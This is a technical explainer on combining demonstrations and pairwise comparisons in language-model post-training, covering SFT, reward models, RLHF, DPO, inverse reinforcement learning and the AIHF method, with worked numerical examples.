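# Learning from demonstrations and learning from comparisons: when to combine them in training AI models

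## Two ways of telling a model what is wanted

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of writing until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This later stage, called post-training, requires information about what good behaviour is, which people have mostly supplied in two forms. They write an example of the wanted behaviour for the model to copy (a demonstration), or they mark the better of two outputs (a comparison). Developers commonly use demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. There is less agreement on how much weight each should get, and on whether the answer changes once models write better than the people who supply the examples.

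### One prompt, three answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The paper includes a few prompts with three answers each: one by a hired labeler, one by GPT-3 (the pretrained model that InstructGPT started from) and one by InstructGPT. One prompt gives a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asks for a shopping list. The labeler wrote only a list of nine ingredients, separated by commas. GPT-3 continued the recipe with a baking time and temperature instead of writing a list. InstructGPT also began with a line about baking, but then listed ten items with amounts, including eight zucchini and a pound of ground beef. The recipe gives an amount only for part of the cheese, so InstructGPT made up most of the amounts. It also listed chopped zucchini pulp,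 which doesn't need to be bought because the cook scoops it out of the zucchini.

As a demonstration, the labeler's list gives a learner a complete answer, including the format, the length and the point at which to stop. But a single example doesn't show which of these features matter. The learner can't tell from it whether amounts would have been welcome, or whether one item per line would have been just as good or better.

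Suppose the learner instead receives a comparison between the two model answers. Almost any judge would pick InstructGPT's, which makes it the chosen response and GPT-3's the rejected response. That verdict carries at most one bit of information. The chosen response includes the made-up amounts and the stray baking line, and the label doesn't mark them as faults. If both models had produced baking instructions, choosing between them could not have shown the learner what a shopping list is. But the comparison includes an example of what to avoid, which the labeler's list lacks. Lambert (2025) similarly says in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that copying teaches one specific response, while preference training teaches what a better response looks like and which kinds to avoid.

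Labelers can provide more than one comparison at a time. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The compared texts can also be written by people. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, included human-written summaries among those their judges compared. The same human text can thus serve as a demonstration or as one side of a comparison, depending on how the training procedure uses it.

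### Copying, as a formula

The standard way to learn from demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model so that the example answers become more probable. The quantity it minimises is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example answer to it, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over that dataset. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes exactly $y$ when given $x$. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so this probability is a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. An answer of two tokens, each with probability one half, has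 a loss of $2\log 2$, or about 1.39, and the loss is zero only when the model is certain to reproduce the example.

At each position, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token the demonstrator wrote. If the demonstrator wrote "zucchini" and the model gives it 60%, the loss is the same whether the other 40% goes to "courgette" or to "gravel". Stiennon and colleagues objected that likelihood training therefore does not separate an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. They also noted that it pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration in the dataset, including poor ones. A third difficulty is that the model trains on other people's text but must later continue its own, so small errors can compound. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this concern back to older work on imitation.

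### Comparing, as a formula

To learn from comparisons, one needs an assumption that connects verdicts to quality. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a numerical score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. If two answers to the same prompt score $r_1$ and $r_2$, a judge prefers the first with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

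where $\succ$ means "beats" and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who wins. They also thought the assumption slightly too generous to people. Human judges slip at some constant rate even when the better option is obvious, so they added a 10% chance of a random verdict.

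A reward model is a network $r_\phi$, with its own parameters $\phi$, that developers fit to recorded verdicts. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is now a dataset of comparisons. This too is a negative log-likelihood, but of the judges' verdicts and not of any text. Since only differences in score enter, adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and the scale has no natural zero. Both Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues put the zero at the average score of the human demonstrations. On that scale, a positive number means that the reward model rates an output above the average human example.

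Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In this formula the prompts come from a dataset, but the answers $y$ come from the model in training, which makes them on-policy data. The second part is the KL penalty. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, which stays fixed during training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes this divergence.

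*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. Without it, the model could move away from outputs like those the reward model was fitted to, which are the only ones it scores accurately, or it could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Moving too far leads to overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls.

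*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a theorem that the best solution to the RLHF objective is the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other improve by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its score.

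Rafailov and colleagues used this form to do away with the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the recorded pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l\big)\big]$$

The loss is averaged over the recorded comparisons. The ratio $\rho_w=\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ is how many times more probable the chosen response is under the trained model than under the reference model, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected response. This is the reward model's loss with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the score, so an answer counts as good to the extent that training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. When training starts from the reference model, both logarithms are initially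 zero and the loss is $\log 2$ for every pair. The loss falls as $\rho_w$ grows relative to $\rho_l$, so it can fall even if the chosen response becomes less probable. Standard DPO works from a fixed set of pairs, whereas RLHF keeps sampling new answers.

A demonstration can also serve as evidence about a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses it to infer the reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue. A model can then train on that reward, much as it would on one learned from comparisons.

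### Where the demonstrations go in

Apart from inverse reinforcement learning, demonstrations can enter a comparison-based training run in three places. These are easy to confuse because the same supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model is often used in two of them.

The most familiar way to combine demonstrations and comparisons is to run SFT first, then begin preference training from the resulting model. Ouyang and colleagues did this, and their SFT models also wrote most of the answers that the labelers compared, so the demonstrations shaped which comparisons were possible. Starting from an SFT model doesn't stop later training from undoing what SFT taught. In their work, a separate KL penalty discouraged the model from moving away from the SFT model during preference training.

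The KL penalty pulls the model toward a reference model throughout training. If the reference is a frozen copy of the SFT model, the penalty discourages outputs that a good imitator of the demonstrations would be unlikely to produce. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the pretrained base model as an alternative, in which case the penalty keeps the model close to ordinary text and does not depend on the demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues preferred the SFT model, and when none was available, they fitted a reference model to the chosen responses.

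The remaining place is the loss itself. Here the developer keeps an NLL loss running beside the preference objective, as an imitation term:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is whatever loss learns from comparisons or rewards (for RLHF, the objective above with its sign reversed), and $\alpha$ is the weight on copying. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used this form with DPO as the preference loss, and divided the NLL by the length of the response. The idea is older than DPO. For agents that play Atari games, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used expert play to initialise the agent and then kept a supervised loss on the same expert play throughout. That loss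 was not an NLL but a margin requirement, under which the expert's action had to have a higher estimated value than any other.

A KL penalty towards the SFT model and an imitation term both hold the model near the demonstrations, but they respond differently when the model stops producing one kind of answer. Suppose the SFT model writes terse answers half the time and chatty ones the other half, and preference training removes the terse ones entirely while leaving the mix of chatty ones alone. The KL divergence is then $\log 2$, about 0.69, which a gain in reward can outweigh. But the NLL on a terse demonstration grows without limit as its probability goes to zero. The difference arises because the KL penalty averages over what the trained model writes, whereas the imitation term averages over the demonstrations.

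### The text to copy need not be human

The target $y$ in the NLL formula need not be written by a person. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) count expert demonstrations, outputs of a teacher model and verified solutions as text supplied from outside the learner. The learner's own outputs can also be targets. Pang and colleagues sampled solutions to maths problems from the model and used those with correct final answers as both the chosen responses and the imitation targets. They added the human-written solution to the correct ones so that there would be something to imitate even for a problem the model never solved. Ouyang and colleagues mixed in a term that raised the likelihood of pretraining text, so its targets were not answers to prompts.

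By 2026, models usually write the target answers for SFT. Lambert judges that synthetic text has largely replaced human text there because strong models now write better answers than most people can produce at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The evidence on comparisons is more mixed. Academic work finds that model-made preferences do about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still guard their human preference data.

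Training can combine copying and judging. When a model learns to imitate one of its own answers because a checker or a judge picked it over others, the loss has the same form as in SFT, but the new information comes from the selection. The formula is the same whether the model imitates a labeler's shopping list or the best of thirty lists it sampled itself, but the two targets pull it towards quite different answers.

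### Doing the task and recognising it done

The basic difference between demonstrations and comparisons is the skill they require, since a demonstrator must be able to do the task, while a judge only has to recognise the better of two results. Christiano and colleagues had in mind robots with many joints and bodies unlike ours, which a person can hardly steer by hand but can watch and assess. Ibarz and colleagues noted that a model that only imitates cannot go much beyond the human it imitates, whereas a judge may prefer behaviour they could never have produced themselves. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a related gap between generation and verification in models, where a network that scores answers is easier to learn than one that writes them.

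Comparisons convey little information, though. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that they provide a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time, and pointed out that a judge who sees only poor and similar behaviour can convey very little. A demonstration can lead a learner directly to behaviour that it would have taken a long time to find through trial and feedback. Judges can also miss errors. For example, a judge who skims the InstructGPT shopping list may well not notice that the amounts are invented.

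Combining demonstrations and comparisons works fairly well while the demonstrations are better than anything the model writes. Copying brings the model up to a decent standard, and comparisons refine it from there. Problems arise once the model's outputs become better than the demonstrations. Starting from mediocre demonstrations may do little lasting harm, because later training can move the model past them. But the penalty for departing from a reference model fitted to those demonstrations now discourages improvement, and an imitation term keeps raising the probability of text that a judge would rank below the model's own. The developer then has to decide whether to lower $\beta$ and $\alpha$, find better text to copy, or stop copying and train on comparisons alone.

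## Theory: what demonstrations and comparisons reveal about a goal

How much weight a demonstration deserves depends on what it shows about the labeler's preferences. Suppose a labeler writes a decent answer and a model writes a better one. The labeler may prefer their own answer, or it may be the best they could write. Both explanations fit the demonstration equally well, but only the first is a reason to keep copying it. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) met this problem before anyone trained chatbots, mostly while working on robots and simulated agents.

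### From behaviour back to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and characterised every reward that would make it so.

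In the simplest case, the reward depends only on the state the agent is in. Let $P_{sa}(s')$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Let $V^\pi(s')$ be the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent collects from $s'$ onwards under its policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions). Lecture slides by Oh, titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition for the policy to be optimal:

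$$\sum_{s'}P_{s\pi(s)}(s')\,V^\pi(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P_{sa}(s')\,V^\pi(s')\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

In words, the agent's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for any behaviour, because every $V^\pi$ is then zero and the two sides are equal. Such a reward therefore doesn't explain why the agent acts as it does.

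Even after such useless solutions are ruled out, many meaningfully different rewards can fit the same demonstration. A labeler who wanted a complete shopping list and one who wanted a short list could both have written the nine comma-separated ingredients in the zucchini example. The two rewards would favour the same answer for that recipe but different answers for a recipe with thirty ingredients. Collecting additional optimal answers to the zucchini prompt would not show which reward the labeler had in mind. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) repeats an observation from 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

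Researchers therefore added assumptions. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the learner only has to find how an expert trades them off. Their example was driving, where people find it hard to write down the trade-offs they make.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, adds an assumption about the demonstrator. It looks for behaviour that matches the demonstrations' average features and is otherwise as random as possible. The result is a demonstrator who is only noisily optimal. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of answers they could have given, the likelihood of the answer $y$ is

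$$P(y\mid x,r)=\frac{\exp\big(\lambda\, r(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\lambda\, r(x,y')\big)}$$

The number $\lambda$ measures the demonstrator's reliability. When $\lambda$ is zero, they pick at random, and as it grows, they pick the best option more consistently. With two options, this choice rule is the Bradley–Terry model. The rule also has the same form as the best RLHF policy, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$ and a reference model that gives every answer equal probability.

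A demonstrator's errors make the reward easier to measure. If a demonstrator always picks the best option, we learn only which option is best. If they instead pick B nine times and C once, we can also estimate how far apart the two are. By the formula, the difference in reward is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, when $\lambda=1$. Cao and colleagues showed how to resolve the ambiguity for demonstrators who choose with this kind of randomness. But the choices still don't determine the scale of the rewards unless $\lambda$ is known, because doubling $\lambda$ while halving every reward changes no probability.

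If the reward can take any value for each option, the most likely reward predicts every option exactly as often as the demonstrators chose it. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derive this in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* and point out that SFT learns the same frequencies in the same idealised setting. IRL therefore improves on copying only if the learner does something further with the reward. For instance, a learner that always chooses the top-scoring option writes B every time and outperforms a demonstrator who slips one time in ten.

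### Slips, limits and values

That improvement depends on C having been a slip. If the demonstrator sometimes really wants C, always writing B is a misreading.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 how general this difficulty is. They described a person by a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. Observing the person reveals only the behaviour that the pair produces. A planner that perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises the opposite reward. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because absurd pairs like these can be about as simple as any sensible one. To separate a person's mistakes from their values, the learner needs an assumption that it can't get from observing behaviour.

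The softmax formula above is such an assumption. It treats errors as random, and as exponentially less likely the more reward they lose. It does not account for systematic errors, so a labeler who repeats an outdated medical fact in every answer looks like someone who values the outdated fact.

A demonstrator's inability causes the same confusion. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but the best they can manage is to spill three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes they could have produced any motion will infer that they wanted to spill it, since they didn't choose any of the many motions that would have spilled less.

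Comparisons solve only part of this problem. The two outputs the judge chose between are recorded, so the learner doesn't have to infer what options the judge had. But it still has to infer why the judge preferred one of them, and the choice alone doesn't show whether the judge missed an error or didn't mind it.

### One likelihood for both signals

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) puts demonstrations and comparisons into one framework by treating each piece of feedback as a noisy choice of the best item from a set of options. A judge chooses between the two outputs shown, while a demonstrator implicitly chooses from everything they could have produced. The framework also covers less obvious kinds of feedback. For example, a person who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it continue, which shows that they expected the rest of its plan to be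 worse than stopping.

If the choices are independent once the reward is fixed, their probabilities multiply:

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid r)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp\big(\lambda_i\, r(c_i)\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_i}\exp\big(\lambda_i\, r(c)\big)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th choice, $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of options it was chosen from, and $\lambda_i$ is the reliability of that kind of feedback. A developer can set one $\lambda$ for writers and another for judges, then look for the reward that makes all the data most likely.

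The formula also explains why demonstrations and comparisons convey different amounts of information. A demonstration chosen from a thousand equally likely answers carries about ten bits, while a comparison carries at most one. But the ten-bit figure assumes that the writer could have produced the other 999 answers and chose not to. Jeon and colleagues warn that because nobody observes this implicit set of options, the learner may assume the wrong set and infer a worse reward.

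They also ran simulations in which the learner asked for whichever kind of feedback it expected to be most informative. Demonstrations were more informative early on, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were more informative later, for refining its estimate of the reward. Ibarz and colleagues used the same order in their Atari work. The calculation takes the option sets as given, so it can't show what happens when the demonstrator can't produce the best answer.

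### An answer that nobody can write

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has three possible answers. A is the best, but only a model can write it. B is good and C is poor. Ten people write demonstrations, of whom nine write B and one writes C. Ten judges then compare A with B, and eight prefer A. Let $\lambda=1$ for everyone, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the exponentials of the rewards for A, B and C.

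A learner that takes the writers to be choosing among all three answers maximises

$$\frac{b^{9}\,c}{(a+b+c)^{10}}\times\frac{a^{8}\,b^{2}}{(a+b)^{10}}$$

The solution gives C its observed share of one tenth and splits the rest between A and B in proportion to how often each was chosen over the other. Judges chose A eight times and B twice. The nine demonstrations of B also count as choices of B over A, because this model assumes that each person who wrote B turned down A. The estimated difference in reward is therefore $r_A-r_B=\ln(8/11)$, or about $-0.32$. The learner ranks A below B, even though four fifths of the people who saw both preferred A.

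Enough comparisons can outweigh the writers' demonstrations. With $n$ comparisons at the same 80% rate, the difference is $\ln\big(0.8n/(9+0.2n)\big)$. This is zero at $n=15$, so the learner ranks A first only when it has more than 15 comparisons.

Now suppose the learner assumes the writers were choosing only between B and C. The likelihood then separates into two parts: the demonstrations depend only on $r_B-r_C$, and the comparisons only on $r_A-r_B$. With the same twenty pieces of data, the estimate of $r_A-r_B$ becomes $\ln 4$, about 1.39.

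| Answers the learner thinks people can write | Demonstrations (B, C) | Comparisons (for A, for B) | $r_A-r_B$ | $r_B-r_C$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 9, 1 | 8, 2 | −0.32 | 1.65 |
| A, B, C | 9, 1 | 12, 3 | 0 | 1.50 |
| A, B, C | 9, 1 | 80, 20 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| A, B, C | 90, 10 | 8, 2 | −2.44 | 2.11 |
| B, C | 9, 1 | 8, 2 | 1.39 | 2.20 |

More data does not fix the problem under the wrong model, as the row with a hundred demonstrations shows. Each further demonstration of B lowers the estimate for A.

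Giving demonstrations less weight only partly solves the problem. If each one counts as $w$ of a comparison, the difference becomes $\ln\big(8/(9w+2)\big)$, and A comes out ahead once $w$ falls below two thirds. But the estimate approaches $\ln 4$ only as $w$ goes to zero, and by then the gap between B and C has shrunk to 0.59, when the demonstrations, read correctly, put it at 2.20. This happens because the learner still assumes that the writers could have chosen A. Once it rates A highly, it can account for nobody having written A only by treating the demonstrations as poor guides to everything else. No value of $w$ gets both gaps right, but a correct account of what the writers could do does so at full weight, so the model of the demonstrator's abilities matters as much as the weights do.

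### What happens when the options are wrong

The example simplifies a problem that Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied in simulation in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. They imagine a shopper who buys the smaller, more expensive of two packets of peanuts because its flashy wrapper is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets infers that they prefer flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

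In the experiments, a simulated person picked the best available path across a grid with patches of lava. A learner then inferred the reward from that choice while assuming a different set of available paths. The median loss from the wrong assumption was zero in every class of error tested. The large losses came when the best path was not available to the person and each set contained paths that the other lacked. The worst of those losses were about ten times the worst in the neighbouring classes. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst path in the learner's assumed set under the true reward, but the learner treats it as the best and so infers the opposite of what the person wants.

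One of their cases closely resembles the three answers. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, so they demonstrated a long route across lava. Another path avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. The learner assumed that the person had considered that path and rejected it, so it learned a badly wrong reward.

A learner will rarely know exactly which options a demonstrator had, so Jonnavittula and Losey compared the risks of overestimating and underestimating them. They proved that if the demonstrator is perfectly rational, in the worst case a learner that overestimates the options becomes certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them learns nothing. This happens when the learner assumes that the person could have done only what they did, because every reward then explains the choice equally well.

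In one experiment, a robot learning to carry coffee compares each human demonstration with noisier or simpler versions of it. The robot assumes the person could also have produced those versions. Even when the person tilts the cup badly, the cup is more upright than in those versions, so the robot infers that it should keep the cup upright and carries the coffee better than the person did.

The proof covers only a perfectly rational demonstrator. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, a learner that allowed for noise tended to become overconfident when it assumed the demonstrator had too few options and underconfident when it assumed too many, which is the reverse of what Jonnavittula and Losey predict. Underestimating the demonstrator's options therefore limits the worst outcome under one model of choice, but may not be a good rule for confidence in general.

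### Training on both signals at once

Li and colleagues turned the joint likelihood into a training method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). It looks for a single reward that fits both datasets:

$$\max_{\phi}\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi_{r_\phi}(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi_{r_\phi}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$ is the policy that RLHF would ideally produce from the reward $r_\phi$. Setting $\alpha=0$ leaves ordinary RLHF. Dropping the requirement that the policy be optimal for some reward leaves DPO with an imitation term (without that requirement, DPO alone admits degenerate solutions).

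Their case for pooling the data is statistical. Suppose two answers are equally good, a hundred demonstrations split evenly between them, and ten comparisons split six to four. RLHF multiplies the even odds from the demonstrations by the six-to-four odds from the comparisons, so it gives the answer that won six comparisons a probability of 60%, even though there are ten times as many demonstrations. AIHF pools all 110 data points, 56 of which favor that answer, and gives it 51%, close to the true 50%. The pooled estimate also has a lower variance than an estimate from either signal alone.

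This argument requires writers and judges to choose by the same rule from the same options. When they didn't, pooling their votes put A below B. Li and colleagues test a case where the demonstrations cover only 45 of 50 possible actions, and AIHF still recovers sensible probabilities for the other five. But they drew 2,000 demonstrations, and 200 comparisons for each pair of actions, which comes to 245,000 comparisons if every pair is included. That many comparisons easily outweigh the gap in the demonstrations.

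In practice, AIHF alternates between improving the model against the current reward and adjusting the reward so that demonstrations score higher relative to the model's own samples, and chosen responses higher relative to rejected ones. Each demonstration thus acts as the chosen response in a comparison that nobody made. If the model writes A where the dataset has B, the update lowers A's score. In an October 2026 restatement, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues defend this on the assumption that expert data are of high quality. They also acknowledge that the likelihood of a demonstration assumes complete information about the available choices.

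The reference model softens this effect because it acts as a graded set of options. An answer that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ almost never writes adds almost nothing to the sum in the denominator, so a demonstrator's failure to write that answer hardly counts against it. With $\beta=1$ and the data of the three-answer example, AIHF would rank A above B as long as the reference model gives A less than half the probability it gives B. A reference model fitted to human writing might well meet this condition, but if the model already writes A regularly, the condition fails and the demonstrations count against the better answer. AIHF is therefore most likely to go wrong when the reference model already writes better answers than the demonstrators do.

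None of the published tests covers that situation. In the 2024 experiments with simulated robots, Li and colleagues took demonstrations from the best-trained agents and comparisons from weaker ones. On the hopping task, demonstrations earned about 3,560 points on average, preferred examples 3,025 and rejected ones 2,345. AIHF clearly outperformed RLHF, as one would expect when the demonstrations are the best data.

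When used to train language models of 160 million and one billion parameters, AIHF again achieved higher scores while staying closer to the starting model. For helpfulness, however, the demonstrations were the 10,000 responses that scored highest on the same reward model used to grade the results. This gives an advantage to a method that uses those demonstrations to shape its reward.

The 2026 results are more modest. Zeng and colleagues trained reward models from a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The version trained on both demonstrations and comparisons averaged 72.6%, against 71.2% for comparisons alone. Nearly all of the difference came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy on difficult chat prompts fell by about a point. They also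 report that the jointly trained policy did better than the alternatives on various downstream tasks. A larger commercial model generated the demonstrations, so their source, too, was probably more capable than the model being trained.

### When a learner can surpass its demonstrators

AIHF has no setting for a demonstrator who is known to fall short. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build a method around one. They drop the softmax model and ask for a bound $\epsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$ falls below the best possible behaviour. The learner keeps every reward that is consistent with all the bounds:

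$$\mathcal{R}=\bigcap_{k}\Big\{\,r:\ \max_{\pi}J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)\le\epsilon_k\Big\}$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $r$, and $\pi_k$ is the demonstrator's policy. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this feasible set.

In the three-answer example, the demonstrations would no longer count against A. They would only limit how far A's reward can exceed the writers' average. With the rewards from the table's last row, A scores about 1.61 above that average, so any bound of at least 1.61 keeps the correct reward in the set. A tighter bound would exclude it. The comparisons could then determine whether A or B is better, among the rewards left in the set.

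Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set can come close to the set of rewards that make ideal behaviour optimal, and they give two sufficient conditions. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost ideally and has tight bounds. The second is that every seriously wrong reward would violate at least one demonstrator's declared bound. Several specialists, each good at something different, can together satisfy the second condition even if none of them is close to the best overall.

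They tested the idea on a grid with twenty hidden shortcuts and up to twenty demonstrators, each of whom knew one shortcut. They measured how far the ideal route fell short of optimal under the learned reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all twenty. Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fits what the demonstrators do most often, and most of them walk past most of the shortcuts.

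A test with a small language model gave similar results. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one arithmetic tool and made dummy calls to the others. Kim and colleagues checked how often the learned model ranked a fully correct answer above one with at most one faulty call. Their method did so 70% of the time on average, while maximum-entropy IRL did so 32% of the time, below the 50% a constant score would get. They tested only the learned scores and did not train a model on them to write better answers.

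The method's weak point is that someone has to know roughly how far each demonstrator falls short. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning these bounds when nobody does. The method also needs a baseline policy that is clearly worse than the demonstrators, to help choose among the rewards that the bounds don't rule out. When a model already writes better answers than its human demonstrators, comparing their answers with the model's would be an obvious way to estimate the bounds, though the paper doesn't try this.

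So a learner can do better than its demonstrators when it correctly recognises their mistakes, or when it combines skills that no single demonstrator has all of. It can also extrapolate, as the coffee robot could because its reward depended on the tilt of the cup, which varied among motions the person could manage. Kim and colleagues credit earlier work on ranked demonstrations with a sufficient condition for this kind of extrapolation. They note that this work guarantees improvement but doesn't recover the rewards that make ideal behaviour optimal.

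Extrapolating beyond the demonstrations requires a trend within them. If A is better than B in the same way that B is better than C, say because it makes fewer factual errors, a reward learned from B and C may already rank A first. But demonstrations of B and C carry no information about an advantage that appears in neither, such as a proof technique that none of the writers know. The learner then needs a judge or checker to evaluate A itself.

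## Theory: what an imitation term adds to learning from comparisons

A comparison between two answers gives the learner no information about other answers, but a language model spreads its probability over an enormous number of them. DPO does not directly control how much probability those other answers receive. A common remedy is to add an imitation term, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen answer.

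### DPO constrains only a ratio

Rearranging the quantity inside the DPO loss gives

$$\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

The second fraction stays constant during training, so the loss depends on the model only through the ratio of the probabilities it gives the two responses. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response 40% and the rejected one 10%. One trained model gives them 80% and 2%, and another gives them 4% and 0.1%. Both have raised the ratio from 4 to 40, so they have the same loss (0.585 at $\beta=0.1$, down from 0.693). But the first model leaves 18% of its probability for all other responses, while the second leaves about 96%.

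Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show the harm this can do in an example with three possible responses, whose true rewards are 1 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for c. The dataset has one comparison, in which a beat b. Since the reference model gives a and b equal probability, the DPO loss reduces to $\log\big(1+(\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta\big)$. This is lowest when b has zero probability, whatever the probability of a. A model that minimizes the loss can therefore give half its probability to c, which isn't in the dataset.

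| Model | a | b | c | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 |
| One solution of DPO | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DPO with an imitation term on a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This DPO solution is worse than the model that training started from. Adding $-\log\pi(a)$ to the loss, with any positive weight, rules out this solution, because the combined loss reaches its minimum only when a has all the probability.

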